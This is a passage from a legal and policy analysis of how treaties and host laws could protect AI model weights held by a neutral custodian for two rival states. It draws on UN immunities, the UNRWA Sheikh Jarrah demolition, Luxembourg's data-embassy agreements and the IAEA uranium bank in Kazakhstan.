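A custodian without a treaty might try to rely on customary law. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias argue in the Lieber Institute's *Hacking International Organizations* (2021) that the UN's protections have become customary law, because so many states have joined the Convention and later treaties repeat its wording. They cite a Dutch Supreme Court ruling that gave the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal immunity from jurisdiction under unwritten law. That ruling concerned lawsuits, so it offers little evidence about archives. Raab-Gray and Marelli (2025), in *Inviolability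 in the digital era*, leave open whether the inviolability of archives is customary law. Both work for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which would benefit if it were customary law.

The phrase "wherever located" protects UN papers in 162 countries because all of them joined the Convention. In a treaty between a custodian and one host, the same words would bind only that host, so a backup of the weights in another country would need a separate promise from that country's government.

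### Whether the rules cover a weights file

If a custodian's treaty copies Article II word for word while the two depositors keep title to the weights, the first difficulty is whether a weights file is a document. It records no decisions or correspondence, and nobody can read it in the ordinary sense.

Lawyers define archives broadly, though. In the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Bancoult No 3) v Secretary of State* (2018), Lord Mance readily accepted that an embassy's archives cover any form of stored information, including computer disks, and that copies of archived documents are inviolable too. Buchan and Tsagourias think the material must also be identifiable as the organization's official records. A host could therefore argue that the verifier is a machine, more like the custodian's generators than its files. The custodian has the better argument, because the verifier's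 weights are stored information whatever they do when someone runs them. No court is known to have ruled on the point. The depositors could settle it by naming model weights in the treaty, as Luxembourg's newer agreements name data and software.

Ownership is a smaller problem for archives because the Convention covers documents "belonging to" the United Nations "or held by it". Raab-Gray and Marelli report that the prevailing interpretation includes information an organization receives from others. The depositors could keep title to the weights without losing this protection.

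The property clause fits a deposit less well. It protects the property "of the United Nations" no matter who holds it, whereas a custodian would hold property belonging to others. Raab-Gray and Marelli discuss a commentary by Reinisch and Burci that limits the clause to things an organization can own under local law, including intellectual property. Buchan and Tsagourias would also include things the organization controls. Raab-Gray and Marelli prefer this broader view, partly because lawyers have not settled whether anyone can own data, but they claim only that it is "legally defensible". The 1947 convention fits better because its definition includes property that an agency administers. The word "entrusted" in the BIS charter has much the same effect for deposits.

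The UN rules explicitly ban executive and legislative interference with property, but describe archives only as "inviolable". This difference matters most if the host state freezes the weights. A ministry could forbid the custodian to run the verifier and still argue that it had left the archive untouched, because nobody had opened or copied the file. The treaty should therefore define deposited weights as both archives and property.

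UN premises include rented buildings and rented parts of buildings. Raab-Gray and Marelli think premises could also include a separate, clearly identified section of a data centre with servers reserved for the organization, though they acknowledge that no state has explicitly endorsed this. They exclude ordinary cloud services, where many customers share the machines. Buchan and Tsagourias exclude any system that runs on equipment outside the organization's physical premises.

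The data would be part of the archives in either case. But if the server room is not part of the premises, police could enter it with a warrant against the landlord or another customer, which would give them physical access to machines they were not allowed to touch. Since physical access is the main danger while the model is running, the custodian should occupy a whole building.

### Copies in other hands

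A custodian might keep a backup with a contractor or release a copy to a depositor, and a thief might steal one. Two British cases and an International Court of Justice judgment help show when legal protection still covers these copies.

The International Tin Council, an organization of tin-producing and tin-consuming states, ran out of money in 1985 while trying to support the price of tin. In the lawsuits that followed in London, private parties wanted to use the Council's documents as evidence. British law gave the Council's archives the same inviolability as an embassy's. Counsel for one of the parties argued that inviolability restrained only the government and the courts, so even a thief could use a stolen document at trial.

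The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected the argument in 1988. Lord Bridge reasoned that inviolability is meant to protect privacy, and that judges would defeat that purpose if they let a violator benefit from the document. The Lords limited the rule to recipients who knew that the document was supplied without authority.

*Bancoult (No. 3)* arose from Britain's removal of the inhabitants of the Chagos Islands, in the Indian Ocean, between 1971 and 1973. Louis Olivier Bancoult, who chairs a group of Chagossian refugees, challenged a marine reserve that Britain created around the islands in 2010. He said its real purpose was to make resettlement impracticable. His main evidence was a cable that the US embassy in London had apparently sent in May 2009 and WikiLeaks had passed to a newspaper. The British government objected that the cable belonged to the embassy's inviolable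 archive.

According to the UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2018), the Supreme Court confirmed that a host country's courts may not use archived documents or copies of them, except in extraordinary circumstances such as state security or after an express waiver. The court held unanimously, however, that the leaked cable had lost its inviolability for all purposes. A case summary, *Bancoult, Regina (on The Application of) (No 3) v Secretary of State*, explains that the copy might have come from the State Department in Washington or a similar source, so it was no longer part of the embassy's archive.

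Buchan and Tsagourias infer from Lord Sumption's judgment in that case that data lose their protection when an organization shares them and gives up control. Raab-Gray and Marelli quote their definition of control as being able to "access, modify and delete the data or transfer it to another actor". They add that control need not be exclusive, so data on a cloud provider's machines can remain protected.

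Raab-Gray and Marelli infer from the International Court of Justice's 1980 judgment on the hostages in Tehran that protection cannot depend on exclusive control. The Court found Iran in continuing breach of the rule on embassy archives while militants claimed to hold American documents and Iranian authorities described their contents. The judgment is better evidence that theft does not end the protection, because the United States had no control at all over the papers the militants had taken. Control does seem to matter, though, for copies that an organization gives away.

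A backup of the weights held by a contractor would therefore stay protected if the custodian could still retrieve and delete it. A copy released to a depositor state would become that state's own file. If the weights appeared on a public website, the host would probably cite *Bancoult*.

If the host's intelligence service stole a copy, the rule on lost or stolen archives would apply. Lord Mance quotes Eileen Denza, a leading authority on diplomatic law, who says the host must return such papers at once and may not use them for any purpose. Returning the copy would achieve nothing, but the ban on use would make it unlawful for the host to run the model or search it for weaknesses.

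The safest technical design, in which the depositors keep the keys, may fail the control test. The custodian can delete or move an encrypted backup but cannot read it or usefully change it. The custodian would therefore meet only part of Buchan and Tsagourias's definition, and a host could argue that a backup on a contractor's servers was outside the archive. The treaty should state that weights remain in the custodian's archives whoever holds the keys.

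### Waiver, function and national courts

The UN can waive its immunity from lawsuits, but only expressly and in a particular case, and a waiver never allows a court to enforce a judgment against UN property. The Secretary-General has a duty to waive an official's immunity when it would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. If a custodian's director had the same duty, the host could ask for a waiver in order to question an engineer who knew how to unlock the system. The depositors should reserve the decision to waive immunity for themselves.

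Immunity also depends on function. According to the International Court of Justice (2025), the UN's protections exist only to safeguard its work, unlike those of states, which rest on sovereign equality. A clinic or school counts as UN premises if its services are part of the agency's mandate. A custodian that rented out spare computing power or did research for one depositor would give the host state a reason to argue that part of the building had lost its protection.

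National judges may read immunity more narrowly than an organization expects. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), Indian fishermen and farmers sued the World Bank's private lending arm in the United States over a coal plant it had helped finance. A 1945 American statute gives international organizations the same immunity as foreign governments. That immunity was almost complete at the time, but American law has since allowed suits against foreign governments over their commercial activities. The US Supreme Court held that the organizations' immunity had narrowed in the same way.

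The judges added that an organization's founding treaty can give it more protection. The UN has such a treaty, which is why American courts had dismissed the Haitian cholera victims' claim three years earlier. A custodian that charged for its services and relied on the statute alone could face lawsuits and demands for evidence about how its system works.

State security is the most worrying exception for a verifier. In 1946, a Canadian court used documents that a defector had taken from the Soviet embassy to convict a man named Rose of passing secrets to the Soviets. It held that immunity could not override a state's "fundamental right of self-preservation". Lord Mance calls the case controversial, but the UK Supreme Court kept an exception for state security. Any host could plausibly claim that a system trusted by two rival powers affects its security.

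### The compound in Sheikh Jarrah

The United Nations Relief and Works Agency for Palestine Refugees in the Near East (UNRWA) has run schools, clinics and aid programmes since 1950. Its Jerusalem headquarters was a compound in the Sheikh Jarrah neighbourhood of East Jerusalem, which Israel has occupied since 1967 and considers its own territory. Israel joined the 1946 Convention in 1949 without reservations.

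In January 2024, Israel accused UNRWA employees of taking part in the 7 October 2023 attacks by Hamas and other armed groups. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 22 October 2025* (2025) sets out what followed. On 28 October 2024 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, passed two laws against UNRWA. One banned it from operating in what Israel regards as its own territory, and the other barred Israeli officials from dealing with it. On 24 January 2025 Israel gave the agency until 30 January to leave its premises in East Jerusalem. UNRWA stopped using the compound, but the UN never gave it up.

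The General Assembly had meanwhile asked the International Court of Justice about Israel's obligations. On 22 October 2025, the Court said by ten votes to one that Israel must respect the inviolability of UN premises, including UNRWA's, and keep UN property free from interference. Vice-President Julia Sebutinde dissented.

Less than seven weeks later, on 8 December, police and city officials entered the compound. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court to hear challenge to laws restricting UNRWA operations* reports that they seized equipment and replaced the UN flag with an Israeli one. UNSCO, the office of the UN's envoy for the Middle East peace process, published a statement condemning the entry and citing the Court's opinion.

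At the end of December the Knesset amended the laws to let the authorities cut off electricity, water, fuel and communications at properties UNRWA used and seize or expropriate certain sites. The amendment also removed the agency from the Israeli statute that gives effect to the UN's privileges and immunities. On 14 January 2026, Israeli forces entered an UNRWA health centre in East Jerusalem and ordered it to close, according to UN News (2026).

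On 20 January, officials of the Israel Land Authority arrived at the Sheikh Jarrah compound with police and bulldozers and demolished most of the buildings. To Vima (2026) reports that, according to an UNRWA spokesman, Israeli forces came at about seven in the morning and removed the security guards first. A week later, UNRWA's buildings in the Shuafat refugee camp lost water and electricity. The state confirmed that suppliers had disconnected ten properties linked to the agency.

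### Israel's arguments

Israel's broadest argument is that it may decide which organizations work on its territory. The International Court of Justice accepted this for Israel itself, where the UN's presence depends on Israel's consent. It rejected the argument for East Jerusalem because an occupying power has no sovereignty over the territory it occupies. A custodian of weights would be on the host's own territory, so it could not rely on the reasoning about occupation. The host could ask it to leave, though the Convention's wording would still forbid the host to seize the building or the files. A host agreement therefore needs a long notice period, and its protections should last until the custodian has removed or erased everything.

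Israel also argued on security grounds, telling the Court that at least 1,462 UNRWA employees in Gaza, nearly 12% of the staff there, belonged to Hamas or other armed groups. It said that Hamas fighters had operated from the agency's schools and that the UN had ignored two decades of warnings. After an investigation, the UN dismissed nine employees who may have been involved in the attacks of 7 October. The Court found that Israel had not substantiated its claim that a significant part of the staff belonged to Hamas or other armed groups.

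The Court's view of immunity did not depend on that finding. It accepted that nobody may use UN immunity to protect activities that conflict with the UN's purposes. But a member state may not revoke that immunity on its own assessment of the facts. The Convention provides a procedure for such complaints, under which the UN must cooperate with the authorities and waive immunity where justice requires it. If the two sides still disagree, they ask the Court for an opinion, which both must accept as decisive.

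This reading is correct, because immunity would protect little if a host could end it by making an accusation. But the procedure offers little to a government that believes an organization is sheltering its enemies. The Secretary-General, who decides whether to waive immunity, also heads the organization under suspicion. The Court took ten months to answer, although the General Assembly had asked for "the utmost urgency". A host that suspected someone had turned the verifier into a spying tool would not wait that long. The depositors would have to offer the host a neutral technical inspection within days, designed so that the inspectors could not copy the weights.

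Officials said the December entry concerned unpaid property taxes and was meant to establish who was using the site. The Convention exempts the UN from direct taxes, though not from charges for utilities. Even a valid debt would not have justified taking equipment, because UN property is immune from requisition and confiscation.

The first of two further arguments is that the site was no longer UN premises because it had been empty for months. The Court had already said that the UN decides whether a facility remains its premises, and that states may set aside its decision only for "the most compelling reasons". Secretary-General António Guterres had written to Israel's prime minister on 8 January that the compound was still UN premises, according to the United Nations' *Condemning in ‘Strongest Terms’ Demolition of UN Palestine Refugee Agency Sheikh Jarrah* (2026). It would also be odd if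 a host could end a site's inviolability by ordering its occupants out.

The second argument is about who owns the land. Some media reports described it as Israeli government property, which UNRWA USA (2026), a support group, denies. Rented premises are inviolable too, so ownership matters less than it might seem.

The December amendment gave Israeli officials domestic legal support. It could not change Israel's international obligations, because a state may not use its own statutes to excuse a breach of a treaty. Every state that joins the Convention also accepts that its own law will let it carry out the terms. But Israeli courts apply treaties mainly through statutes, so the amendment may have removed the rule that an Israeli judge would otherwise have enforced. Depositors should prefer a host whose constitution ranks treaties above ordinary laws, so that parliament cannot remove the protection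 by passing a new law.

### Protests and remedies

After the demolition, Guterres urged Israel to stop and to "return and restore" the compound, which was the first remedy the UN sought. Hadja Lahbib, a European commissioner, called the demolition a violation of the 1946 Convention (Lahbib, in *Statement by Commissioner Lahbib on the demolition of the UNRWA compound*).

The UN cannot sue Israel at the International Court of Justice, because only states can be parties to cases there. It can obtain advisory opinions, and the Convention makes them decisive in disputes between the UN and a member. But the General Assembly did not invoke that clause when it requested an opinion in 2024. It also asked only what Israel's obligations were, so the Court did not decide whether Israel had broken them or what it would owe if it had. Israel rejected the opinion.

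Israeli courts have not provided a remedy either. Ten Palestinian residents and two human rights organizations challenged the laws in Israel's High Court, which heard the case on 3 August 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court questions claims of petition against UNRWA restrictions* reports that all three judges asked for evidence of harm to a particular person. Justice Ofer Grosskopf suggested that the petitioners withdraw. He accepted that the laws had clearly reduced UNRWA's ability to operate, but the agency was not a party to the case. It may have chosen not to sue because that would have suggested that Israeli courts have authority over UN premises in East Jerusalem.

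Israeli forces later seized another UNRWA site, the Kalandia Training Centre, on 25 August, having entered it in July when about 80 students and 45 staff were inside. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu justified the seizure by citing UNRWA employees' involvement in terrorism and the attacks of 7 October, according to i24NEWS's *UN condemns 'unlawful seizure' of UNRWA facility in East Jerusalem* (2026). The Brussels Times' *Diplomatic coalition condemns alleged breach of UN protections in East Jerusalem* (2026) reports that fifteen diplomatic missions, including those of Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, jointly called the seizure unlawful.

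A month later, Guterres warned that UNRWA's work and entire mandate were in jeopardy (WAFA, *UN chief warns UNRWA work and mandate in 'jeopardy'*, 2026). As of early December 2026, Israel is not known to have returned the compound or paid compensation, and the General Assembly is not known to have asked the Court for another opinion.

The UN may still receive compensation. After assassins in Jerusalem killed its mediator, Count Folke Bernadotte, the Court advised in 1949 that the UN could claim damages from a state. Israel paid compensation the following year. In 2010 Israel paid the UN $10.5 million for damage to its buildings and other losses in Gaza.

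### Inviolability against an unwilling host

UNRWA was in an unusually weak position. Israel did not choose to host it as a neutral body, a war was under way, and the government regarded the agency as an accomplice of its enemy. A country that had invited a custodian and gained prestige or income from it would have more reason to keep its promises. But UNRWA had advantages that a custodian would lack, including a treaty with 162 parties, the backing of the UN, and an opinion from the International Court of Justice issued before the police arrived.

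Inviolability made the entry a breach of a treaty Israel had accepted and gave the UN a claim for restitution or compensation. Because of it, governments could also condemn the seizure without first deciding whether the accusations against UNRWA were true. These consequences might deter a host that depends on its reputation for neutrality, but they did not deter Israel, and the Convention could not physically keep the bulldozers out.

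The authorities in Jerusalem could also stop much of the agency's work from outside by disconnecting the electricity. A verifier would be even more vulnerable to this than a clinic. A power cut is probably a form of interference under the Convention, but the Convention does not mention utilities. The 1947 agreement on the UN's New York headquarters commits the American authorities to supplying public services such as electricity and water. A custodian would need the same promise and its own generators, with enough fuel to finish an orderly shutdown.

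UNRWA had almost fifteen months of warning between the first laws and the demolition. Files, unlike buildings, can be moved in that time or erased in minutes. The depositors could agree in advance that certain acts by the host, such as a bill to cancel the custodian's immunity or an order to vacate, would require the custodian to confirm that its backups abroad were intact and then erase the weights at the threatened site. They would have to set that trigger early, because a host that wanted a copy might not begin with a public law.

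## Luxembourg's agreements for Estonian and Red Cross data

The 1946 Convention was written with paper and buildings in mind. Luxembourg has since signed three agreements that explicitly protect servers, software and data, with Estonia in 2017, Monaco in 2021 and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in 2022. They are the closest models for a treaty on weights, because in each one the owner stores files in another country and expects that country's officials not to read them.

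### Why Estonia keeps copies of its registers abroad

Estonia runs much of its government online, and a wave of cyberattacks in 2007 showed how badly an outage could hurt the country. It wanted a copy of its essential data that it could use "even when systems are down at home" (Kalantar, 2017, *Estonia to open world's first virtual data embassy*). GovInsider's *Estonia sets up “data embassy” in Luxembourg* reports that Estonia chose ten priority databases, including the treasury's information system and the registers of pensions, businesses and identity documents. ComplexDiscovery also lists the land and population registers, and says the site is a data centre in Betzdorf, in eastern Luxembourg.

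Euronews (2019) reports that Estonia tested Microsoft's commercial public cloud in 2014 but preferred a state as host, and puts the yearly cost at €200,000 to €300,000. Whatever security a company offers, only a state can promise that its own police will stay out, and Luxembourg was willing to do so. Estonian World's *Estonia to move ahead with the “data embassy” concept* explains that Luxembourg was also a trusted ally with state-owned data centres certified to keep running through unplanned failures, which Estonia lacked at the time.

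### What the 2017 treaty protects

The treaty makes the rooms inviolable. No Luxembourg official may enter them without the approval of Estonia's authorised representative, and the rooms are exempt from search, requisition, attachment and execution (the enforcement of a judgment against property). The equipment and licences that Estonia installs there are immune from every form of legal process. Including the licences was sensible, because a court could otherwise stop the servers by taking away a software licence.

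The data count as Estonian state archives and are also inviolable. Estonia may encrypt its communications with the site, and Luxembourg may not censor or restrict them.

Luxembourg's government told parliament in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation du Agreement between the Grand Duchy of* (2017) that the site is not legally an embassy and that the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations does not apply to it. International and EU law govern the treaty, and Luxembourg's own law fills any gaps. Estonia therefore has the protections written into the treaty and cannot rely on the general law of embassies for others. Siim Sikkut, then Estonia's chief information officer, overstated Estonia's position when he told Euronews that the site was "our territory, our jurisdiction".

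Two omissions in the treaty would matter for weights. It gives no immunity to people, so a Luxembourg court could summon a technician who knew how to unlock the system. It also lists the measures it forbids instead of banning interference in general, so a minister who ordered the operators to stop running a model could argue that this was not a search, requisition, attachment or execution.

Luxembourg has a similar agreement with Monaco. It hosts a duplicate of Monaco's government cloud, according to Monaco Life's *Monaco establishes its first e-Embassy in Luxembourg*. Luxembourg's Council of State, which advises on bills, noted that Monaco wanted the copy at least 150 kilometres from its territory and that the agreement was much more detailed than Estonia's on some points (Conseil d'État (2022)).

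### The Red Cross agreement, article by article

The Red Cross's agreement is a better model for a verifier than Estonia's because the Red Cross has a greater need for secrecy. It holds medical records of people affected by wars and talks confidentially with the armies fighting in them. If its files leaked, the people in them could be harmed and governments might stop admitting its staff. The agreement was signed on 1 June 2022 and has been in force since 5 September 2023. Its text is in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation de l'Accord entre le Grand-Duché de Luxembourg* (2022).

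The ICRC began in 1863 as a private association under Swiss law, and no government sits on its governing body. Luxembourg nonetheless agreed to treat it as an intergovernmental organization. This suggests that a custodian of weights could get strong protection without being an organization of states, although few private bodies have the ICRC's standing.

Suppose a custodian has signed the same text with its own name in place of the ICRC's. It runs the verifier on dedicated servers in a locked room it rents, and keeps a backup with a commercial cloud company whose customers share machines.

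Article 1 defines the protected "Data and Information Systems" to include software and any data stored or processed on the equipment. This covers a weights file whether a court regards it as software or as data, so its protection doesn't depend on whether it is a document. The Estonian definition covers only what is "stored". The word "processed" helps a verifier because it covers the model while it is running, along with the secrets it is processing.

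The same article defines the data centre as "the part of a facility" that Luxembourg provides or the organization rents locally. The locked room fits this definition, but the cloud backup probably doesn't, because a cloud customer pays for computing and storage rather than for a particular part of the building.

Article 4, which protects premises and property, repeats the UN Convention's ban on interference by ministries, courts and parliaments, and adds that Luxembourg may not interfere "by cyber means". The agreement does not define that phrase, but Raab-Gray and Marelli, the ICRC lawyers, take it to cover anything the state does remotely to the data or equipment, including surveillance and accessing, altering or disrupting data. Article 4 forbids secret copying by the host more clearly than either the UN Convention or the 1930 charter of the Bank for International Settlements does, though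 the depositors would still struggle to prove a breach.

Article 5bis makes the data centre inviolable. Officials need the ICRC's approval to enter, but the agreement presumes this approval in a fire or other emergency that requires immediate action and could endanger safety. Raab-Gray and Marelli defend the exception by arguing that a fire could destroy the servers of many other customers while no ICRC staff are in the building. As they point out, the article on ordinary premises has no such exception, so the ICRC's offices are better protected from entry than its server room.

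A server room that holds weights needs the stronger rule. Firefighters could do little with an encrypted disk, but a running model is decrypted inside the machine, and a host could use a false alarm to send in specialists. A government that feared the verifier might also declare an emergency. The custodian could reduce this risk by keeping its own fire crew on site and setting the machines to erase the decrypted copy whenever someone enters without permission. The host could then interrupt the checks by entering, but it would not get the weights, which the custodian could restore from a backup.

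Article 5bis probably would not apply to the cloud company's servers, so police investigating another customer could seize a machine that also held the backup.

Under Article 5quater, equipment and licences that the data centre needs to operate count as the organization's assets and are immune from legal process. Raab-Gray and Marelli note that this includes rented equipment. The article would help a custodian that leased AI chips, because the leasing company could not get a court order to repossess them during a payment dispute. It would not protect the cloud company's machines from that company's creditors, because those machines are outside the data centre.

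Article 6 of the Red Cross agreement is the most valuable one for weights. It treats as archives all data, systems and equipment that "belong to, are used or held by" the organization, wherever they are, so depositors could keep title to the weights, as under the UN Convention. The article also forbids executive, administrative, judicial and legislative interference with the archives, whereas the UN Convention applies that ban only to property. An order to stop running the verifier would therefore breach Article 6.

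Article 6 is also the main protection for the cloud backup, but the backup is on equipment shared with other customers. Read literally, the article makes any server the custodian "uses" inviolable, including every other customer's files. A court would be reluctant to go that far and would probably protect only the custodian's files. The police could then hold the machine but would have to avoid looking at those files. That may be tolerable for a backup, which can stay encrypted until the custodian needs it, but running the verifier there would be reckless.

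Article 7 protects the organization's communications, including data in transit, against interception. The organization may use any encryption it likes, and the protection extends to traffic that other companies handle for it in Luxembourg. But Luxembourg is landlocked, so its cables lead into Belgium, France or Germany, none of which signed the agreement. Austria's government pointed out in 2024 that agreements of this kind bind only the parties (CCDCOE's *Diplomatic and consular law*). A custodian with its own servers can choose when and by what route to send a copy, whereas a cloud company may move copies between its sites automatically, including sites abroad.

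It is less clear whether Article 7 would stop the host from blocking the export of a copy. The custodian could call this interference with its communications, and the host could reply that export controls regulate what is sent, not how it is sent. A separate exemption from export restrictions covers "goods and materials", which, like "articles" in the UN Convention, may not include files.

### The host's duties to help

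Luxembourg must protect any data centre it provides to the ICRC against intrusion and damage, to the same standard as its own. This duty does not apply to commercial data centres, because the authorities may be unable to secure them to that standard. A custodian that rented space from a company to limit the host state's involvement would have less protection against intruders.

Luxembourg must also warn the ICRC of cyberattacks that it knows could affect the ICRC's systems, but the agreement does not expressly require it to stop an attack. Raab-Gray and Marelli connect this omission to the ICRC's independence, since an organization that relied on the host's security services to defend it might no longer look neutral. Two rivals relying on a custodian would have more reason to worry, because a service that monitors the custodian's network to protect it is well placed to copy the data there.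 They might also reasonably accept an agreement that requires the host only to warn of attacks.

Unlike Estonia's treaty, the agreement protects people. The ICRC's employees and individual contractors cannot be arrested or called as witnesses over their official acts. The same protection would prevent a host from forcing a custodian's engineer to testify about how to unlock the weights. The organization can waive the protection, however, so depositors would want a say in that decision. It must also give the foreign ministry its contractors' names and functions, which an intelligence service could use to choose whom to recruit. On a shared cloud, the custodian might not know the names of all the technicians who could reach its files.

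### Disputes and termination

Both agreements send unresolved disputes to three arbitrators, whose decision is final. They differ in how easily a host could obstruct the process.

Under Estonia's treaty, each side has two months to appoint an arbitrator. If any of the three seats is still empty after three months, either side may ask the president of the International Court of Justice to fill it. The Red Cross agreement sets no deadline and lets the president appoint only the third arbitrator, so if Luxembourg refused to name its own, nobody would have clear authority to name one for it. Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania refused to appoint panel members under their peace treaties after the Second World War, and the Court advised in 1950 that the UN Secretary-General could not form the panels without their appointees. Estonia's wording is clearly better for protecting weights. Neither text provides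 for urgent orders while a case is pending, even though a host could copy the weights long before the arbitrators met.

Either side may end Estonia's treaty with 24 months' notice and the Red Cross agreement with six months' notice. Six months is enough time to move a file, but it may be too short to find another acceptable host, negotiate a treaty and build a secure site there. A custodian with only one working site could therefore face a gap in verification.

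After termination, Luxembourg may hand the archives and equipment only to the owner's authorised representative. If it cannot identify one, it must protect them as it protects its own archives and wait for a "legal representative". This clause is valuable to Estonia because its government might one day be in exile, but it does not specify who decides who the legal representative is. If two governments claimed to be Estonia's, Luxembourg would have to choose between them, much as Britain did with Venezuela's. The standard of protection is also poor for secrecy, because Luxembourg's officials can read Luxembourg's own archives.

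### The limits that EU law places on the promise

Luxembourg's Council of State questioned Article 9 of the Red Cross agreement before parliament approved the agreement (Conseil d'État (2023)). The article lets the ICRC follow its own rules on personal data instead of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Council noted that the GDPR has no express exemption for international organizations and that the EU's top court had not ruled on the question. It doubted that a treaty between Luxembourg and one organization could narrow a regulation that applies directly in every member state.

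The Council also questioned Article 10, under which Luxembourg must keep ICRC data out of any future treaty on sharing data for criminal cases. It thought this might complicate negotiations with other states and harm cooperation with the EU.

The objections concern personal data, but EU law also limits what Luxembourg can promise in other areas. A member state cannot sign away powers that belong to the EU, and the 2022 freeze of Russian reserves shows how quickly the EU can bind every company in its territory. If the Council of the European Union ordered a similar freeze on a verifier in Luxembourg, Luxembourg's government would have to break either its host agreement or EU law. Estonia has a vote in the EU and the ICRC has wide sympathy there, but rival powers from outside the EU might have neither. They should choose a host outside the EU or get the EU to sign the host agreement too.

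### Bahrain's law and Saudi Arabia's draft

A host can also protect foreign data through its own legislation, without a treaty, as Bahrain did with *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* (Ministry of Legal Affairs, 2018, English version). Under the decree, a foreign customer's data in a Bahraini cloud data centre falls under the exclusive jurisdiction of the customer's home state. This includes results that the customer computes there, so the decree would cover a verifier's verdicts as well as its weights. But it does not make the building or the machines inviolable.

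The law suits a customer with one home state but would be dangerous for two rivals. It lets the home state's courts order the cloud company to disclose the data, and Bahraini authorities must enforce a final order on request. If both depositors were customers, a court in either state could order the company to hand over any copy it could read. If the custodian were the customer, the courts of the country where it was registered would have that power.

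Saudi Arabia consulted the public in April and May 2025 on a draft Global AI Hub Law, which was still a draft a year later. It provides for three kinds of site:

- a private hub, which is reserved for a guest country and operates exclusively under its laws
- an extended hub, where an operator runs its own or its users' workloads under the guest country's law
- a virtual hub, where foreign customers' workloads run in a shared environment under the law of a designated foreign state.

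A private hub would be most like the custodian's locked room, and a virtual hub most like its cloud backup. Like Bahrain's law, the draft is weak when a file is jointly owned, because "the guest country's law" does not determine the outcome when two guest countries disagree.

A statute is also easier to revoke than a treaty. A state that changes its own law normally needs nobody else's consent and owes foreign users nothing under international law unless it has made them a separate promise. A treaty still binds a state after its parliament passes a contrary law, and the other party can demand arbitration if the text provides for it. Bahrain's cabinet can remove a country or a data centre from the scheme by regulation, without repealing the law, and the protection then lasts another 120 days.

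Bahrain's 120 days is only about two months shorter than the six months' notice in the Red Cross agreement, so a treaty does not necessarily give much more time. The larger difference is that Luxembourg cannot shorten the six months alone, whereas Bahrain could abolish the 120 days by amending its law. A statute is still worth having alongside a treaty, because local judges and police are more likely to know and apply it. Bahrain's law would allow this combination, since it leaves any additional protection under treaties intact.

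### The World Economic Forum's framework

In May 2026, the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* proposed a global framework for what it calls digital embassies, which would run AI systems as well as store data. The Forum wrote the paper with Bain & Company, a consultancy that could earn fees from advising on such projects. The framework is meant to support negotiations between governments and does not include treaty clauses.

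It covers five subjects: political commitment, the legal basis, data management, technical safeguards and operating rules. Several recommendations would suit a custodian of weights. The host should permit end-to-end encryption in which no intermediary holds the keys. The operators should log all requests for access or disclosure, including the host's, and an independent body, such as a joint commission, should regularly review the logs. The operators should also rehearse moving the workload elsewhere, so that a diplomatic dispute does not leave the owner without service.

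The Forum treats treaties and host statutes as alternatives, saying that treaties provide strong inviolability and that governments can introduce statutes more quickly. Speed is a poor reason for rivals to rely on a statute, because the host can withdraw it without their consent.

The paper also suggests that governments begin with "trusted political allies". That is sensible for a small country short of computing power, but two rivals are unlikely to share an ally they both trust that much. The framework assumes one guest with clear wishes, but a custodian of weights would have two guests who might want opposite things.

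### Agreements between friends

Luxembourg and Estonia both belong to the EU and NATO, and Luxembourg calls the ICRC its most important humanitarian partner. Luxembourg also wants to be known as a centre of digital trust, so breaking one of these agreements would damage a business it is trying to build. No public report describes a host trying to break one, and no arbitrator is known to have interpreted one.

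The lack of incidents is weak evidence of how the agreements would work for weights. Luxembourg has little to gain from reading Estonia's land register, and Estonia keeps the originals at home, so threatening to withhold the copies would give a host little leverage in peacetime. A host would have far more to gain from copying a verifier, because the copy would help it or an ally deceive one or both depositors. Public records also would not include a theft that the owner never noticed.

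## The international uranium fuel bank in Kazakhstan

Since 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, has owned 90 tonnes of enriched uranium at a nuclear plant in Kazakhstan. The uranium is a reserve for countries that lose their normal supply of reactor fuel. Kazakhstan guards it for the agency, and it is more strategic than the data Luxembourg protects for Estonia, which Luxembourg has little use for.

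### A reserve of last resort

Most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium, which countries usually buy on the open market. A country that fears losing its suppliers might build its own enrichment plant, which can also make material for bombs. The fuel bank is meant to give countries less reason to build such plants, according to World Nuclear News' *Chinese transit assured for LEU Bank*.

The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the bank in December 2010, and in 2011 Kazakhstan offered to host it. Kazinform's *Kazakh Parliament ratifies agreement on IAEA Low Enriched Uranium Bank* reports the energy minister as saying that the agency accepted because the country had long experience in supplying uranium, modern infrastructure and no nuclear weapons. Donors pledged $150 million to set up the bank and run it until 2036. The United States and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit,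 gave about a third each, and the European Union, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Norway gave most of the rest.

The French company Orano supplied 32 cylinders of uranium to the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen, in eastern Kazakhstan, in October 2019, and Kazakhstan's national company, Kazatomprom, supplied 28 in December. Together the cylinders hold enough uranium for the first load of one large reactor or for three later refuellings, as Jawerth explains in *Fully Stocked and Operational*.

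A country can buy from the bank only if exceptional circumstances have cut off a power plant's supply and neither the market nor another government can replace it. The country must also accept full IAEA inspections, have a clean finding in the agency's latest report and face no open compliance question before the Board. The IAEA's Director General decides whether a request qualifies, and the buyer pays the full cost of restocking. Making supply depend on compliance makes sense for fuel, because inspectors don't need the fuel to judge compliance, but it makes less sense for an AI verifier, which would itself be used to judge compliance.

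The donors gave money and the agency bought the uranium in its own name, so no state can ask for it back. A dispute over who governs a donor country, like the one that trapped Venezuela's gold, would not affect the bank. Those who deposit a verifier could gain the same advantage by giving the custodian title to the weights. But they would then have to trust its director and board, and two rivals would probably each insist on a veto over release, which would again require the custodian to know who speaks for each state.

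### How the agency and Kazakhstan divide the work

The IAEA and Kazakhstan signed their host agreement in August 2015, and it took effect on 31 January 2017. The text appears in Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic* (2016) and, in French, in the IAEA's *Accord entre l’Agence internationale de l’énergie atomique et le gouvernement* (2017).

| Matter | The IAEA | Kazakhstan |
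|---|---|---|
| Uranium | Owns it and decides who may buy it | Has no vote on release |
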